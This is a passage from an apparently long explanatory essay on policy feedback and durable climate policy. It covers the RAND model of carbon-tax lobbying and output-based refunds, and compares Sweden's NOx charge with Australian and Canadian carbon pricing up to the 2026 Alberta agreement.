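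American health insurance had all three, although many reformers regretted the result. In the 1930s the government gave prepaid hospital plans a tax exemption. Members liked the plans, so withdrawing the exemption would have been unpopular at once. Over the following years employers, hospitals and doctors learned to work with private insurance, and colleges trained people to administer it. Workers without it saw what others were getting and wanted it too. Membership of the Blue Cross plans rose from 600,000 in 1937 to about 6 million in 1940 and more than 15 million in 1945. A small tax decision had created a large constituency for private insurance, and each year of growth made universal public insurance harder to achieve.

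Levin and colleagues used the carbon tax that British Columbia introduced in 2008 as an example of a deliberate attempt to make a policy last. The tax started at 10 Canadian dollars a tonne and rose by 5 dollars a year. The provincial government returned the revenue by cutting other taxes, which helped to win over business. It also shared revenue with towns and school boards that had promised to become carbon neutral, and they would lose the money if a later government repealed the tax. Levin and colleagues thought the government should have done more to show people that the carbon tax was paying for their income tax cuts. People who didn't know this could resent the tax while enjoying the cuts. The province ended the tax for consumers in 2025.

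Strengthening a policy's first supporters can make it harder to win over others. BP and Shell supported emissions trading in Britain and the European Union early on, partly because they hoped to shape the rules and get credit for cuts they had already made. Both later lobbied the British government to oppose European fuel rules that would have penalised oil from Canada's tar sands. A government that relied on their support would have found it difficult to move from emissions trading to such fuel rules.

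Levin and colleagues prefer policies that begin small and become stricter in steps. They argue that a sweeping law usually fails to pass, and if it does pass, the shock can provoke enough resistance to wreck it. The airline case is evidence for the opposite approach, because Congress decided at the outset to abolish the Board, though it allowed a few years for the Board to wind down. A policy that begins small generally leaves the old institutions in place, as the tax reform did, and opponents can use them to regroup. It may also entrench a weak standard, as Levin and colleagues acknowledge. Their advice seems most useful where reformers lack the votes to remove the old institutions.

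The first policy can also build support for the wrong technology. Early subsidies in California helped manufacturers sell cheap wind turbines that worked badly, which encouraged the belief that renewable energy was unreliable. Germany paid for research into several turbine designs and offered investors in wind power better immediate returns. By the time the market grew, Germany had firms ready to supply it and to support stronger policies.

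Jordan and Matt (2014), in *Designing policies that intentionally stick*, examined a climate policy for which self-reinforcing feedback seemed unlikely from the start. They complained that researchers often looked only at helpful or accidental feedback and so had little to tell a designer who faces organised resistance. A pension gains defenders as soon as it pays out, but a limit on emissions gives some firms a reason to attack it, and the firms that will profit from it may not exist yet. The designer therefore has to constrain the opposing firms while waiting for the others to grow. Jordan and Matt describe their case as exploratory, and a single case of this kind is better for identifying what designers need to consider than for testing whether their designs will work.

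### Foresight and hindsight

Politicians have sometimes predicted feedback correctly. When Medicare became law in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson was rightly confident that older people would defend it. He invited the leaders of the American Medical Association, which had opposed the programme, to what they thought was a press conference about Vietnam, then manoeuvred one of them into promising reporters that doctors would obey the new law. Some of Medicare's sponsors also expected it to lead to similar insurance for other groups, but Patashnik and Zelizer note that this did not happen.

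Researchers have also had some success in predicting which reforms will last. The 2010 Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform, let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until the age of 26. Levin and colleagues argued in 2012 that this provision had already created a constituency and would be hard to reverse. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have replaced much of the Act but kept the provision. The prediction was fairly easy, because millions of families were receiving a benefit they could see and nobody had to organise them.

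Predicting what firms will build is harder. Congress knew that the airline law would abolish the Board, but the growth of hub networks surprised many economists who had argued for deregulation. Hubs were among the largest investments that tied airlines to the new system, so even in Patashnik's best case, the designers had not planned an important part of the feedback.

Patashnik's theory is difficult to use as a guide because its two conditions describe what groups do after a reform has passed. A historian can check whether airlines invested and old alliances broke up, but a legislator drafting the bill has to guess. The choice of cases adds to the difficulty. The political scientist Andrea Campbell has criticised feedback researchers for mostly studying policies where feedback appeared, so they cannot say how often a similar design produced none. Patashnik included failures as well as successes,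 but he chose his cases knowing how each had turned out. Jonathan Oberlander, who wrote a history of Medicare, doubted that anyone could deduce a programme's feedback from its institutions alone.

Patashnik and Weaver propose a more modest use of the research, giving analysts a checklist of risk factors and warning signs to consider before a law passes. They apply it to the Affordable Care Act. Many of the weaknesses in the older cases were visible in the text of the laws. The 1988 Medicare law started premiums before some of the benefits, and the 1996 farm law left the 1949 law in place as a fallback. Yet Social Security also collected taxes from people years before it paid them a pension, and it became one of the most popular programmes in the country. An analyst using the checklist in 1935 would have been right to flag this problem but wrong to forecast failure, because the checklist could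 not have shown that Congress would fix it.

Levin and colleagues accept that most of the processes they hope to use have happened by accident and are as likely to worsen a problem as to solve it. They advise analysts to work through several possible futures and ask what could plausibly follow from a policy in each, instead of making one prediction. They trace in words who might come to support a policy and why, but do not estimate how large a group of clean-energy firms would have to become, or how quickly, before it could outweigh the industries lobbying against it.

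## A model of carbon pricing and political coalitions, 2013 to 2015

A modeller has to let politics change along with the industry to estimate how large a group of clean firms must become before it can outweigh its opponents. Climate economists already had large computer models that simulated energy systems over many decades, but they generally treated future policy as an input to these models.

The AMPERE project, for example, compared several of these models. In *The Impact of Near-term Climate Policy Choices*, Eom and colleagues (2015) studied what happens if governments do too little before 2030 and still want to keep greenhouse gases at a fairly safe level. They extended countries' Cancún Agreements pledges for 2020 to 2030 at a low level of ambition. Even with well-timed policies, the switch to clean technology was fastest between 2030 and 2050. After a weak start, it had to be faster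 still to make up for the extra emissions.

The study shows how much harder delay makes it to cut emissions, but it assumes that governments in the 2030s will make the cuts. The models do not include lobbying by the owners of coal plants built in the meantime.

*The effect of near-term policy choices on long-term greenhouse gas transformation pathways* (Isley, Lempert and colleagues, 2015) presents a model in which early policies create the conditions for their own continuation. The model draws on Patashnik's idea that reforms last when they create lasting constituencies. The 2013 RAND report describes an earlier version in full. That version simulates a single industry that starts with 200 firms selling the same product and paying a carbon tax. In each simulated year, firms produce, invest and do research, customers choose between them, and new firms replace those that fail. The firms then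 lobby over the tax, and the government sets the rate for the following year.

### Prices, customers and research

Each firm owns machines of various ages. On average they emit *a* tonnes of carbon for every unit of the product and make *b* units for every hour of labour. If *p* is the carbon price, *w* the hourly wage and *m* the firm's markup, the firm charges

*P* = *ap* + (1 + *m*)*w*/*b*

The markup applies only to labour, and the firm passes the carbon tax on to customers at cost.

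Customers move gradually towards cheaper firms. If *A* is the average price in the market, a firm's market share *f* changes each year as follows:

new *f* = old *f* × [1 − *χ*(*P* − *A*)/*A*]

Here *χ* measures how quickly customers respond. If *χ* is 1, a firm with 20 per cent of the market that charges 10 per cent less than average grows to 22 per cent. It can then afford better machines and cut its price again, so one or a few firms tend to end up dominating the industry.

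Total sales are *D* = *C*/*A*ᵉ, where *C* is the consumers' budget and *e* measures how strongly they react to price. The budget grows at a fixed rate, less the damage from climate change. RAND used ten versions of the economy, in which *e* ranged from 0.10 to 0.16, so a 10 per cent rise in the average price cut sales by only 1 to 1.5 per cent. Leaving aside investment and research, the firm's profit is

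*W* = *m*(*w*/*b*) × *f* × *D*

A higher carbon price doesn't change the firm's profit on each unit, because customers pay the tax. It affects the firm by changing how many units it sells.

Firms spend a fixed proportion of their labour costs on research, which they divide between copying competitors and inventing something new. If a firm spends *R* on invention, its chance of success that year is 1 − exp(−*zR*), where *z* is a constant, so each extra dollar raises that chance by less than the last. A successful firm can buy a better machine, and the size of the improvement is random.

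The firm also decides what share, *σ*, of its invention budget to spend on reducing carbon instead of labour. If the smallest possible carbon improvement is *l* and the largest is *u*, the firm can improve by at most *l* + *σ*(*u* − *l*). Suppose *l* is 1 per cent and *u* is 11 per cent. A firm that spends half the budget on carbon can improve by up to 6 per cent, while one that spends nothing on carbon still improves by 1 per cent if it invents anything.

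The firm chooses *σ* based on how much carbon costs it compared with labour, and on which kind of research looks more promising. RAND took its starting values from the American electricity industry, which emitted 0.15 tonnes of carbon per megawatt-hour and produced 4.45 megawatt-hours per hour of labour. At the model's wage of $57 an hour, labour costs about $12.80 per megawatt-hour. A carbon price of $50 a tonne adds $7.50. If both kinds of research are equally promising, the firm divides its research budget in proportion to these costs and spends about 37 per cent of it on carbon. A perfectly rational firm would spend the whole budget on one kind, but the modellers rejected that rule because real firms do not behave that way.

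Firms base this decision on the carbon price they expect, which they learn from experience. If the government repeatedly announces one price and settles for a lower one after lobbying, firms stop believing the announcements and spend less on carbon research. A weak policy can therefore slow the growth of the clean firms that would have lobbied to strengthen it.

### Which firms want a higher carbon price

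A higher carbon price increases a clean firm's market share only if the firm emits less carbon per hour of labour than the market as a whole. This follows from the two equations for price and market share.

Suppose the average firm uses two hours of labour and emits 0.5 tonnes per unit, while a very efficient firm uses one hour and emits 0.4 tonnes. Labour costs $10 an hour, including the markup. With no carbon price, the efficient firm charges $10 and the average firm charges $20. With a carbon price of $50 a tonne, they charge $30 and $45. The efficient firm's price rises from half the average to two thirds of it, so the firm wins customers more slowly, even though it emits less per unit.

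A higher carbon price also raises the average price and reduces total sales, which hurts everybody. A firm wants a higher carbon price only if it would take more sales from rivals than it would lose from the drop in total sales. In the model, every firm must join either the lobby for a higher carbon price or the lobby for a lower one, whichever would raise its profit. RAND found that the low-price lobby usually had more influence, because its members stood to lose more than the other side stood to gain.

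### How the government sets the price

Before it hears from the lobbies, the government estimates the social cost of carbon, the total harm done by one more tonne, valued in today's money. In the model, harm depends on all the carbon emitted so far. It rises gradually, with occasional jumps that represent catastrophes such as the collapse of an ocean current. If emissions are constant and only one jump lies ahead, with damage rising at the same rate on both sides of it, RAND's formula for the social cost *p*₀ reduces to

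*p*₀ = *Y* × [*h*/*r* + *j* exp(−*rT*)/*E*]

*Y* is the size of the economy, *h* the share of it that one extra tonne destroys each year, and *r* the rate at which the government discounts the future. *j* is the share of the economy lost each year after the jump, *T* the number of years until the jump, and *E* the tonnes emitted each year. An extra tonne does a little damage every year from now on and also brings the jump slightly closer.

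The government recognises the full size of a catastrophic jump only when it is near, and its estimate of the damage from emissions then rises sharply. Once the jump has happened, the estimate falls sharply, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent the jump. The government therefore has less reason to charge a high carbon price just after the jump than just before it.

The lobbies then try to move the price away from *p*₀. RAND adapted a well-known model of trade policy by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, in which a government cares about both public welfare and what lobbies offer it. The offers could be campaign contributions, or money spent on persuading officials that other social needs matter more. To accept a price of *p*, the government requires at least

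*G* = *k*(*p* − *p*₀)²

The larger *k* is, the harder the government is to move. Beyond certain limits it will not move at all. Suppose each extra dollar on the carbon price is worth *H* to the high-price lobby and costs the low-price lobby *L*. As long as those amounts are constant and the price stays within the limits, it settles at

*p* = *p*₀ + (*H* − *L*)/2*k*

In an invented case, the government's estimate is $30, *H* is 2 million dollars, *L* is 3 million and *k* is 0.1 million.

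| Who lobbies | Carbon price | Low-price lobby pays | High-price lobby pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $30 | – | – |
| Low-price lobby only | $15 | $22.5 million | – |
| High-price lobby only | $40 | – | $10 million |
| Both | $25 | $22.5 million | $10 million |

When both sides lobby, they spend $32.5 million to move the price by $5. The government would have accepted $2.5 million for the same change if nobody had bid against it. The two sides spend the other $30 million offsetting each other's offers. The price ends up below the government's estimate, but without the high-price lobby it would have been lower still, at $15. A constituency can therefore have a large effect on a policy even if it loses every year.

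The new carbon price changes what firms invest in and which of them grow. Some firms then change sides, and the following year the government faces a different balance of lobbies.

### Running the model many times

Nobody knows how easily a government in 2060 will give in to lobbyists, or how quickly firms will find ways to cut carbon. RAND acknowledges that there are few data on how easily lobbying influences governments. It therefore used exploratory modelling, as in the terrorism insurance study.

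In 1993, the computer scientist Steve Bankes had distinguished this use of models from prediction. An engineer can compare aircraft designs on a computer because tests have shown that the program predicts how real aircraft fly. Nobody can test a model of future politics that way, but it can still show what would follow from each set of assumptions, and analysts can then look for what the successful cases have in common. Lempert and colleagues describe this as running the analysis backward, from a plan to the conditions that would make it fail. In their study of a Californian water agency, they considered six uncertain factors. The agency's plan became too expensive only when three of them combined: rainfall fell by at least a tenth, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

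A policy may work in 70 per cent of the runs only because the analyst included many futures in which success was easy, so the number of successful runs does not give the probability that the policy will work.

RAND's modellers first used history to discard implausible versions of the economy. They tried 15,000 combinations of 19 economic quantities, such as how quickly machines wear out, and ran each combination 100 times to account for chance. These 1.5 million runs covered 1950 to 2010, without a carbon tax or lobbying. The modellers kept only the runs that roughly matched history in economic growth, labour productivity, the fall in carbon per unit of output, and the market share of firms that would have opposed a carbon price.

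Only 183 runs passed, and they came from 20 of the combinations. Those combinations matched history in an average of about nine of their 100 runs, so luck played a large part even in the combinations that fitted best. The modellers chose the ten that differed most from one another as starting points for the future.

They then ran about 20,000 cases, each covering 75 years, varying 17 uncertain quantities. These included how promising carbon research was, how fast demand grew, how optimistic firms were about their own lobby, and how firmly the government resisted pressure. They held the assumptions about climate damage fixed to keep the experiment manageable.

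They planned to compare several policy designs. A government could start with a higher or lower tax, exempt existing equipment from it for some years, revise the price every year or once a decade, return the revenue to citizens or firms, or announce emission targets up to a century ahead.

RAND proposed to judge these choices by their regret, the difference between how well a policy does in a particular future and how well the best policy would have done there. The best policy here means charging the true social cost of carbon every year, with perfect information and no lobbying. The modellers acknowledged that another policy could occasionally do better, because the calculation ignores how the price affects research. No policy causes much regret if clean technology turns out to be cheap and abundant, because almost any policy will succeed, or if it never appears, because every policy fails.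 A policy can cause much regret only in the futures in between, where the first government's choice makes a difference.

### What the 2013 experiments found

In the 2013 experiments, technology had more influence than politics on how fast the industry reduced its carbon per unit. The most important quantity was *l*, the improvement an inventing firm gets even if it spends nothing on carbon research. This improvement happens even without a carbon price to direct research towards it. How firmly the government resisted lobbying also mattered, but the other details of its bargaining with firms made little difference.

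The high-price lobby was generally strongest when carbon research was more promising than labour research. It was weaker when firms invented and copied quickly, because they became too similar for any of them to gain much from a carbon price. This creates a conflict for policy designers, who want clean technology to spread quickly but also need some firms to stay ahead and defend the policy.

The modellers also found a strong lobby for a high carbon price in some cases where carbon research was poor. In these cases, a few firms had become so good at saving labour that they were taking over the market. Their rivals, who made up most of the industry, wanted a higher carbon price to slow the leaders, whose carbon technology was relatively weak. So a group can support a climate policy for years without planning to reduce its own emissions much.

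Grandfathering, which exempts existing equipment from a new tax, produced the most surprising result. Governments often offer such exemptions to placate established firms, and RAND's modellers expected this one to weaken opposition. More established firms did join the lobby for a high carbon price, but the exemption had little or no effect on how fast the industry decarbonised.

Opposition to the tax began with new firms, which paid it on every machine while their rivals paid nothing. Each increase put them further behind, so they lobbied hard against it. Established firms began lobbying too as they replaced their old machines. While the exemption lasted, the low-price lobby's payments were ten times as large as without it. Its members' market share would have been a misleading measure of the opposition, because the lobby had fewer established firms but its members were far more determined.

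The simulated firms did not anticipate the end of the exemption. The modellers argued that the policy would have looked even worse with more far-sighted firms, because those firms would have been less willing to support a high price they would soon have to pay.

### Returning the revenue by market share

In the 2015 article, Isley and colleagues found that the design of a carbon price can significantly affect long-run decarbonisation, and that decarbonisation is faster if the government returns the revenue to firms in proportion to their market share. Economists call this an output-based refund, because a firm receives more if it produces more, however much it emits. Isley and colleagues attribute the faster decarbonisation to the constituency the refund creates.

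Suppose two firms make 50 units each. The clean firm emits 0.2 tonnes per unit and the dirty firm 0.8, and the carbon price is $50 a tonne. The clean firm pays $500 and the dirty firm $2,000. Without a refund, both have a reason to oppose the tax. If the government divides the $2,500 equally between them, each receives $1,250. The clean firm is then $750 better off than with no tax, and the dirty firm is $750 worse off.

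The refund changes the politics without changing the total amount firms pay in tax. A one-dollar increase in the carbon price would have cost the clean firm $10 and the dirty firm $40, but with the refund the clean firm gains $15 and the dirty firm loses $15. In the lobbying equation, *H* now equals *L*, so the carbon price settles at the government's own estimate instead of below it. This calculation assumes that product prices and sales stay the same, whereas firms in the 2013 model pass the tax on to customers. If they pass on the refund as well, the clean product becomes $15 cheaper and the dirty one $15 more expensive. The average product price stays the same at first, so the clean firm can win customers without the whole industry losing any.

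The clean firm's stake changes as it grows. The table assumes that the two firms still make 100 units between them.

| Clean firm's output | Refund per unit | Clean firm's total gain | Gain on each unit it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | $37 | $270 | $27 |
| 50 units | $25 | $750 | $15 |
| 90 units | $13 | $270 | $3 |
| 100 units | $10 | $0 | $0 |

The clean firm's total gain is largest when it has half the market. Before then it earns a large refund on each unit but sells few units, and afterward it sells more but there is less dirty production to pay for the refund. Its gain falls to $270 at 90 units and to zero when the dirty firm closes, because the clean firm then gets back exactly what it pays. By then the policy may have achieved its aim in this industry. But if the clean firm still emits 0.2 tonnes per unit and the government wants zero emissions, the policy's constituency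 will have weakened before emissions reach zero.

### When the refund would work less well

If every firm emits the same amount per unit, the refund gives each firm back what it paid, and none gains from a higher price. The 2013 finding that rapid copying weakens the high-price lobby suggests that the industry could reach this point well before it is clean.

Another problem is that a dominant firm gets back much of the tax it pays. A firm with half the market gets back half of any extra tax, so a carbon price of $50 costs it only $25 for each additional tonne. With 90 per cent it would pay $5, and a monopolist would pay nothing. A firm that noticed this would have much less reason to cut its emissions. The simulated industry tends towards a few large firms, so the policy might become less effective just as its main beneficiary becomes powerful.

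The refund also weakens the reason to consume less. In the example, a tax alone raises the average price by $25, so people buy less of the product, but the refund removes that incentive. This loss is small in the 2013 model because its consumers hardly react to prices. It would be larger for a product that people can easily do without. Measuring decarbonisation per unit of output would not reveal the loss, since each unit can become cleaner while people buy more units. In the historical figures RAND used, carbon per unit fell by about 2.2 per cent a year but output grew by 3.2 per cent, so emissions rose.

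A refund to power companies would strengthen the clean ones but leave out some other useful firms. A company that insulates houses, for example, reduces the need for electricity but produces none, so it has no share of the electricity market and would get no refund.

### The politics the model leaves out

The model holds the policy's architecture fixed, so it can show whether a refund leads to a stricter policy, but not whether a government short of money would keep the revenue or repeal the tax. Its results concern the policy's strictness and direction, and they assume the policy's text stays in place.

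In the model, only firms lobby. Citizens buy the product and suffer from climate change, but they cannot lobby, even if they receive the revenue. Comparing payments to firms with payments to households in this model is therefore bound to favour firms, because the model leaves out one of the main political arguments for paying households, which is that voters might defend the payments.

The rule that every firm must join a lobby also matters, because real firms can save money by letting others lobby for them. In Coate and Morris's model, this was a reason for the tariff to lapse. RAND's modellers defended the rule by assuming that lobbies can deny other benefits to non-members. They also left out every other industry. A steelmaker, for example, has a strong interest in the price of the electricity it buys but belongs to neither lobby.

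Spending figures from the United States fit the model's prediction that opponents of a carbon price are usually stronger. According to *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (2023), organisations opposed to climate action spent over 2 billion dollars on lobbying Congress between 2000 and 2016, about ten times as much as environmental groups and renewable energy companies. But the supporters counted here include campaigners as well as firms. The amounts are also weak evidence of how far either side moved policy, since competing lobbies can spend heavily and still cancel each other out.

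Lobbying can also rise sharply when a major bill is before Congress. *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* (2025), which models climate lobbying, notes that one bill to cap American emissions accounted for 14 per cent of all lobbying expenditure at the time. In the 2013 model, firms bargain over the tax every year, so the model does not include a rare vote that decides whether the policy exists.

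Other researchers would struggle to check how much these simplifications affect the 2015 result. CoMSES Net, a network of scientists who build such models, listed a mathematical description of the model by Isley and colleagues but found no public code.

### Later models with political feedback

*Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (2019) describes a model in which the feedback comes from investors' beliefs. Investors influence one another's expectations of a carbon policy, and the policy becomes more likely as more of them expect it. The effect is small until a vast majority is convinced, so this feedback could help complete a change already well under way but would do little to protect a first policy while most investors still doubted it.

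*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that connects public opinion and behaviour with government policy, the cost of clean technology and the climate. Moore and colleagues ran the model 100,000 times after using past observations to narrow the range of assumptions. The results fell into five groups, with warming by 2100 ranging from 1.8 to 3.6 degrees Celsius above the average for 1880 to 1910. The cost of clean technology was important, as in the 2013 experiments, and so were the public's perception of climate change and how readily political institutions respond to it. A lobbying model that includes only firms cannot show the effect of public perception, and a refund to firms would do little to change that perception.

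## Climate policies put to the test, 1992 to 2026

In Isley and colleagues' simulations, an industry cut its carbon faster when firms got the carbon-price revenue back in proportion to their market share. By the time they published this result in 2015, Sweden had run a similar refund for a different pollutant for 23 years. Australia, Canada and the United States tried other ways to win support for climate policy, and each has since repealed at least part of what it introduced.

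### Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge

Burning fuel at high temperatures produces nitrogen oxides, which were acidifying Sweden's soil and overloading its waters with nutrients. In 1992 Sweden began charging large power plants, factories and waste incinerators 40 kronor for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emitted.

A boiler's NOx emissions depend on how its operators run it, so plants subject to the Swedish NOx charge had to measure them continuously. According to the OECD's *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge*, monitoring cost too much to include small plants. Charging only the large ones would have put them at a disadvantage, so the government returned the money to them in proportion to the useful energy each produced. The government adopted this refund to keep competition fair, but it also meant that plants with low emissions for their output profited from the charge.

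The charge initially covered plants producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year, according to Sterner and Höglund's *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*. Sweden later extended it to plants producing at least 25 gigawatt-hours.

Nitrogen oxide emissions from the plants covered by the charge fell by 35 per cent within 20 months, according to the OECD. Swedish plants also need permits that limit their emissions, and these contributed to the fall. An evaluation by Naturvårdsverket, the Swedish environmental protection agency, found that the permits set a minimum reduction and the charge encouraged plants to go further, at a lower cost than stricter permits. *Emission efficiency and the Swedish charge and refund system for nitrogen oxides* (Larsson, 2015) used data on firms from 1992 to 2013 and found that a higher charge reduced emissions per unit of energy across all industries combined.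 In separate estimates for each industry, the clear effect was in the wood industry.

The charge has survived several changes of government. Sweden raised it to 50 kronor in 2008, which roughly made up for sixteen years of inflation, so the charge kept most of its original strictness. Anthesis' *Slutrapport NOx finansiering*, a consultancy report on funding further cuts, treats the refunded charge as an existing policy that new subsidies would supplement.

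It is harder to show that the clean plants kept the charge in place. They profit from it every year, as the 2015 model would predict, but that does not prove they lobbied for it. The refund also weakens opposition, since the plants as a group get all their money back, and a charge that few people oppose can last for decades through inertia.

### Australia's two-year carbon price

Australia's carbon price began on 1 July 2012. About 500 of the country's largest polluters paid 23 Australian dollars a tonne in the first year and 24.15 dollars in the second, according to the Centre for Public Impact. The government planned to replace the fixed price with a permit market in July 2015.

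The Labor government spent heavily to reduce opposition. According to a committee of the Parliament of Australia, it offered manufacturers 1.2 billion dollars over seven years to help them become cleaner, coal mines 1.3 billion and steelmakers 300 million. Households received income tax cuts and higher benefits.

Before the carbon price took effect, opposition leader Tony Abbott had promised to repeal it. He won the September 2013 election. The Senate voted 39 to 32 for repeal on 17 July 2014 (Bryson 2014, *Australia Repeals Carbon Tax*), and the repeal applied from 1 July.

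Households had little reason to defend the carbon price, because Abbott's government let them keep the tax cuts and higher benefits they had already received as compensation. It cancelled only a further round of tax cuts planned for 2015. Australia's *Clean Energy Legislation (Carbon Tax Repeal) Act 2014* also required price cuts so that customers would receive the savings from repeal.

Industry is a more difficult case for the theory. Firms that used a lot of energy and competed with foreign producers received free permits in proportion to their output. The most carbon-intensive industries initially got enough to cover 94.5 per cent of their average emissions per unit of output. A plant at least 6 per cent cleaner than its industry's average therefore gained from the carbon price, much like a clean plant in Sweden. These firms did not save the carbon price. They had received the permits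 for only two years, and a firm deciding whether to invest in cleaner equipment knew that the likely next prime minister had promised to abolish the reward for doing so.

Some of the accompanying policies survived. Abbott's government lacked a Senate majority and had to make concessions to pass the repeal. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, it agreed to keep the national renewable energy target and the agency that funds renewable research. The government also wanted to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank that lends to clean energy projects, and the Climate Change Authority, which advises on targets. *Bills Digest no. 3 2014–15* (St John and Swoboda, 2014) describes the bills for both, but neither body was abolished. The year after the repeal, parliament cut the renewable target from 41,000 gigawatt-hours to 33,000.

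Australia has since returned to charging large industrial sites for carbon. Abbott's party introduced emission limits for them in 2016, and a Labor government tightened the limits in 2023. A site that emits more than 100,000 tonnes a year now has a limit that depends on its output and generally falls by 4.9 per cent a year. It must buy credits if it exceeds the limit and earns them if it stays below. Households pay no separate carbon charge and receive no rebate.

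### Canada's consumer charge

Canada introduced two federal carbon prices in 2019. One was a charge on fuels such as petrol and natural gas, and it started at 20 Canadian dollars a tonne of emissions. The other applied to large industrial emitters. Provinces could run their own system instead if it was strict enough.

The government returned most of the fuel charge to households. The rebate depended on province and family size, but not on how much fuel the family used, so households that used less fuel received more than they paid in carbon tax. According to an early official estimate, 80 per cent of households did.

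By early 2025, Canada's consumer carbon charge added 17.61 cents to a litre of petrol, according to Narcity's *Everything you need to know about gas prices & rebates*. That came to almost 9 dollars on a 50-litre tank. The last quarterly rebate for a family of four in Ontario was 302 dollars, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025). That would have covered the charge on about 34 tanks, though most families also paid it on their heating.

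Opponents nevertheless succeeded in presenting the charge as a cause of high living costs. In October 2023 the government exempted heating oil for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces and led other provinces to demand exemptions too. The Conservatives campaigned to abolish the charge. Mark Carney, whose Liberal Party had introduced it, scrapped it on his first day as prime minister in March 2025. The government set the rates to zero from 1 April and sent the final rebates later that month.

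### What people knew about their rebates

In a 2022 study, the political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues tested whether rebates win support. They surveyed Canadians in five provinces five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the first rebates. Ontario and Saskatchewan had the federal charge and rebate. British Columbia and Quebec had their own carbon prices, while Alberta repealed its carbon tax during the study and came under the federal system in 2020. The first survey had 3,313 respondents, and 899 people completed all five.

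Support for carbon pricing hardly changed. In Ontario it ended within two percentage points of where it began, and in Saskatchewan it rose five points to 32 per cent. Party loyalty mattered far more. In the last survey, 75 per cent of Liberal supporters in Ontario favoured carbon pricing, compared with 32 per cent of Conservatives. In Saskatchewan the figures were 81 and 13 per cent.

Many people did not know they had received any money. Just after the rebates went out, only 55 per cent of respondents in Ontario and 75 per cent in Saskatchewan correctly believed they had received one. They also underestimated the amount:

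| Province | Average estimate of the rebate | Actual average rebate |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | $149 | $217 |
| Saskatchewan | $268 | $444 |

Telling people what they had received did not make them more supportive of carbon pricing. In the fourth survey, the researchers showed a random half of 605 respondents in the two provinces a mock tax return with their own rebate marked on it. These people raised their estimates of the rebate, but they became less likely to think that it covered what the tax cost them, and this latter change was concentrated among Conservatives.

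Switzerland had been refunding part of its carbon tax since 2008 through a discount on everyone's health insurance. Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed 1,050 residents in December 2019. Only 12 per cent knew that the public got the money back, and 85 per cent did not know about the discount, which was worth 5.35 francs a month. The researchers asked half the respondents to find their insurance forms and showed them a sample form with the amount highlighted. Their support for the existing tax rose modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but their support for a higher tax did not. In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have increased both the tax and the rebate.

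The experiments measured the effect of being told about a rebate, which may differ from the effect of receiving one for years. The Canadian surveys also ended when the policy was only a year old. The federal government later made the rebate easier to notice by paying it four times a year, usually by direct deposit, but the policy still ended. By then the charge had reached 80 dollars a tonne, which made the cost more visible too.

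### Canada's industrial price

Canada kept its industrial carbon price when the consumer charge ended. Most provinces use an output-based pricing system, described in the Government of Canada's *Industrial carbon pricing in Canada*. Regulators set a standard for emissions per unit of product. Plants above the standard have to pay, and those below it earn credits to sell or save.

The Canadian system rewards cleaner plants, as the Swedish refund does, but with credits they can sell. Sweden pays its refunds from the charges it collects, so refunds and charges always balance. In Canada, a regulator sets the standard for emissions per unit of output, and if it is too easy to meet, plants earn more credits than anyone needs to buy.

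| Plant | Emissions | Under a Swedish refund | Under the Canadian standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 tonnes | Gains the charge on 15 tonnes | Earns 20 credits |
| Dirty | 60 tonnes | Pays the charge on 15 tonnes | Needs 10 credits |

In the Canadian system, the clean plant has twice as many credits as the dirty plant needs, so the price of credits falls. This happened in Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry. The official, or headline, price there was 95 dollars a tonne, but credits sold for as little as 20 dollars, according to Mondaq's *Implementation of the Canada Alberta MOU*. At that price, a plant that cut its emissions by 1,000 tonnes would get 20,000 dollars for its credits instead of 95,000. In a May 2026 release, the Prime Minister of Canada admitted that the country's carbon credit markets "are not working". Cheap credits also weaken the constituency the system is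 supposed to create, because the cleanest firms have less to lose if it ends.

Ottawa could have imposed its own carbon pricing system on Alberta but chose not to. Environment minister Julie Dabrusin described this as a gesture of cooperation, according to paNOW's *Feds didn’t push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation* (2026).

### The agreement with Alberta

Canada's federal government and Alberta set a new price path in an agreement that the Prime Minister published in May 2026. The federal government then adopted the same headline prices for industrial systems across the country. Alberta also promised a minimum price for traded credits from 2030.

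| Year | Earlier national schedule | New headline price | Minimum price of Alberta's credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $110 | $95 | None |
| 2027 | $125 | $100 | None |
| 2030 | $170 | $115 | $60 |
| 2035 | No price set | $130 | $80 |
| 2040 | No price set | $140 | $110 |

The agreement lowered the headline price but could strengthen the policy by raising the price of credits. The new headline price for 2030 is about a third below the old one, and if inflation averages 2 per cent a year, 140 dollars in 2040 will be worth only about 106 dollars in 2026 money. But firms have little reason to respond to the headline price when they can buy credits for 20 dollars. A minimum of 60 dollars would triple what Alberta's cleaner plants had been getting for their cheapest credits, and the two governments aim for a market price of 130 dollars in 2040. Older credits are exempt from the minimum until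 they expire, so the existing glut could delay the effect.

The agreement also makes repeal more expensive. Ottawa and Alberta will offer investors carbon contracts for difference, in which a government guarantees a price for a project's credits and pays the difference if the market price is lower. The two governments will split the cost equally, up to 600 million dollars each, for up to 75 million tonnes of emission cuts. That would cover an average shortfall of 16 dollars a tonne. If either government repeals its carbon pricing law or breaks its commitments on carbon markets, it becomes solely liable for the contracts. The sum is small compared with either government's budget, but investors holding these contracts would have a direct interest in how the market is run.

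Alberta got a lot in return. Ottawa confirmed that it would not introduce a planned cap on oil and gas emissions, and suspended its clean electricity rules while the courts consider them. It also committed to a process for approving a new oil pipeline to the Pacific. The two governments made the pipeline and Pathways, a large carbon capture project, dependent on each other. The Canadian Climate Institute estimated that the deal as a whole would do little to reduce emissions, according to The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions* (2026).

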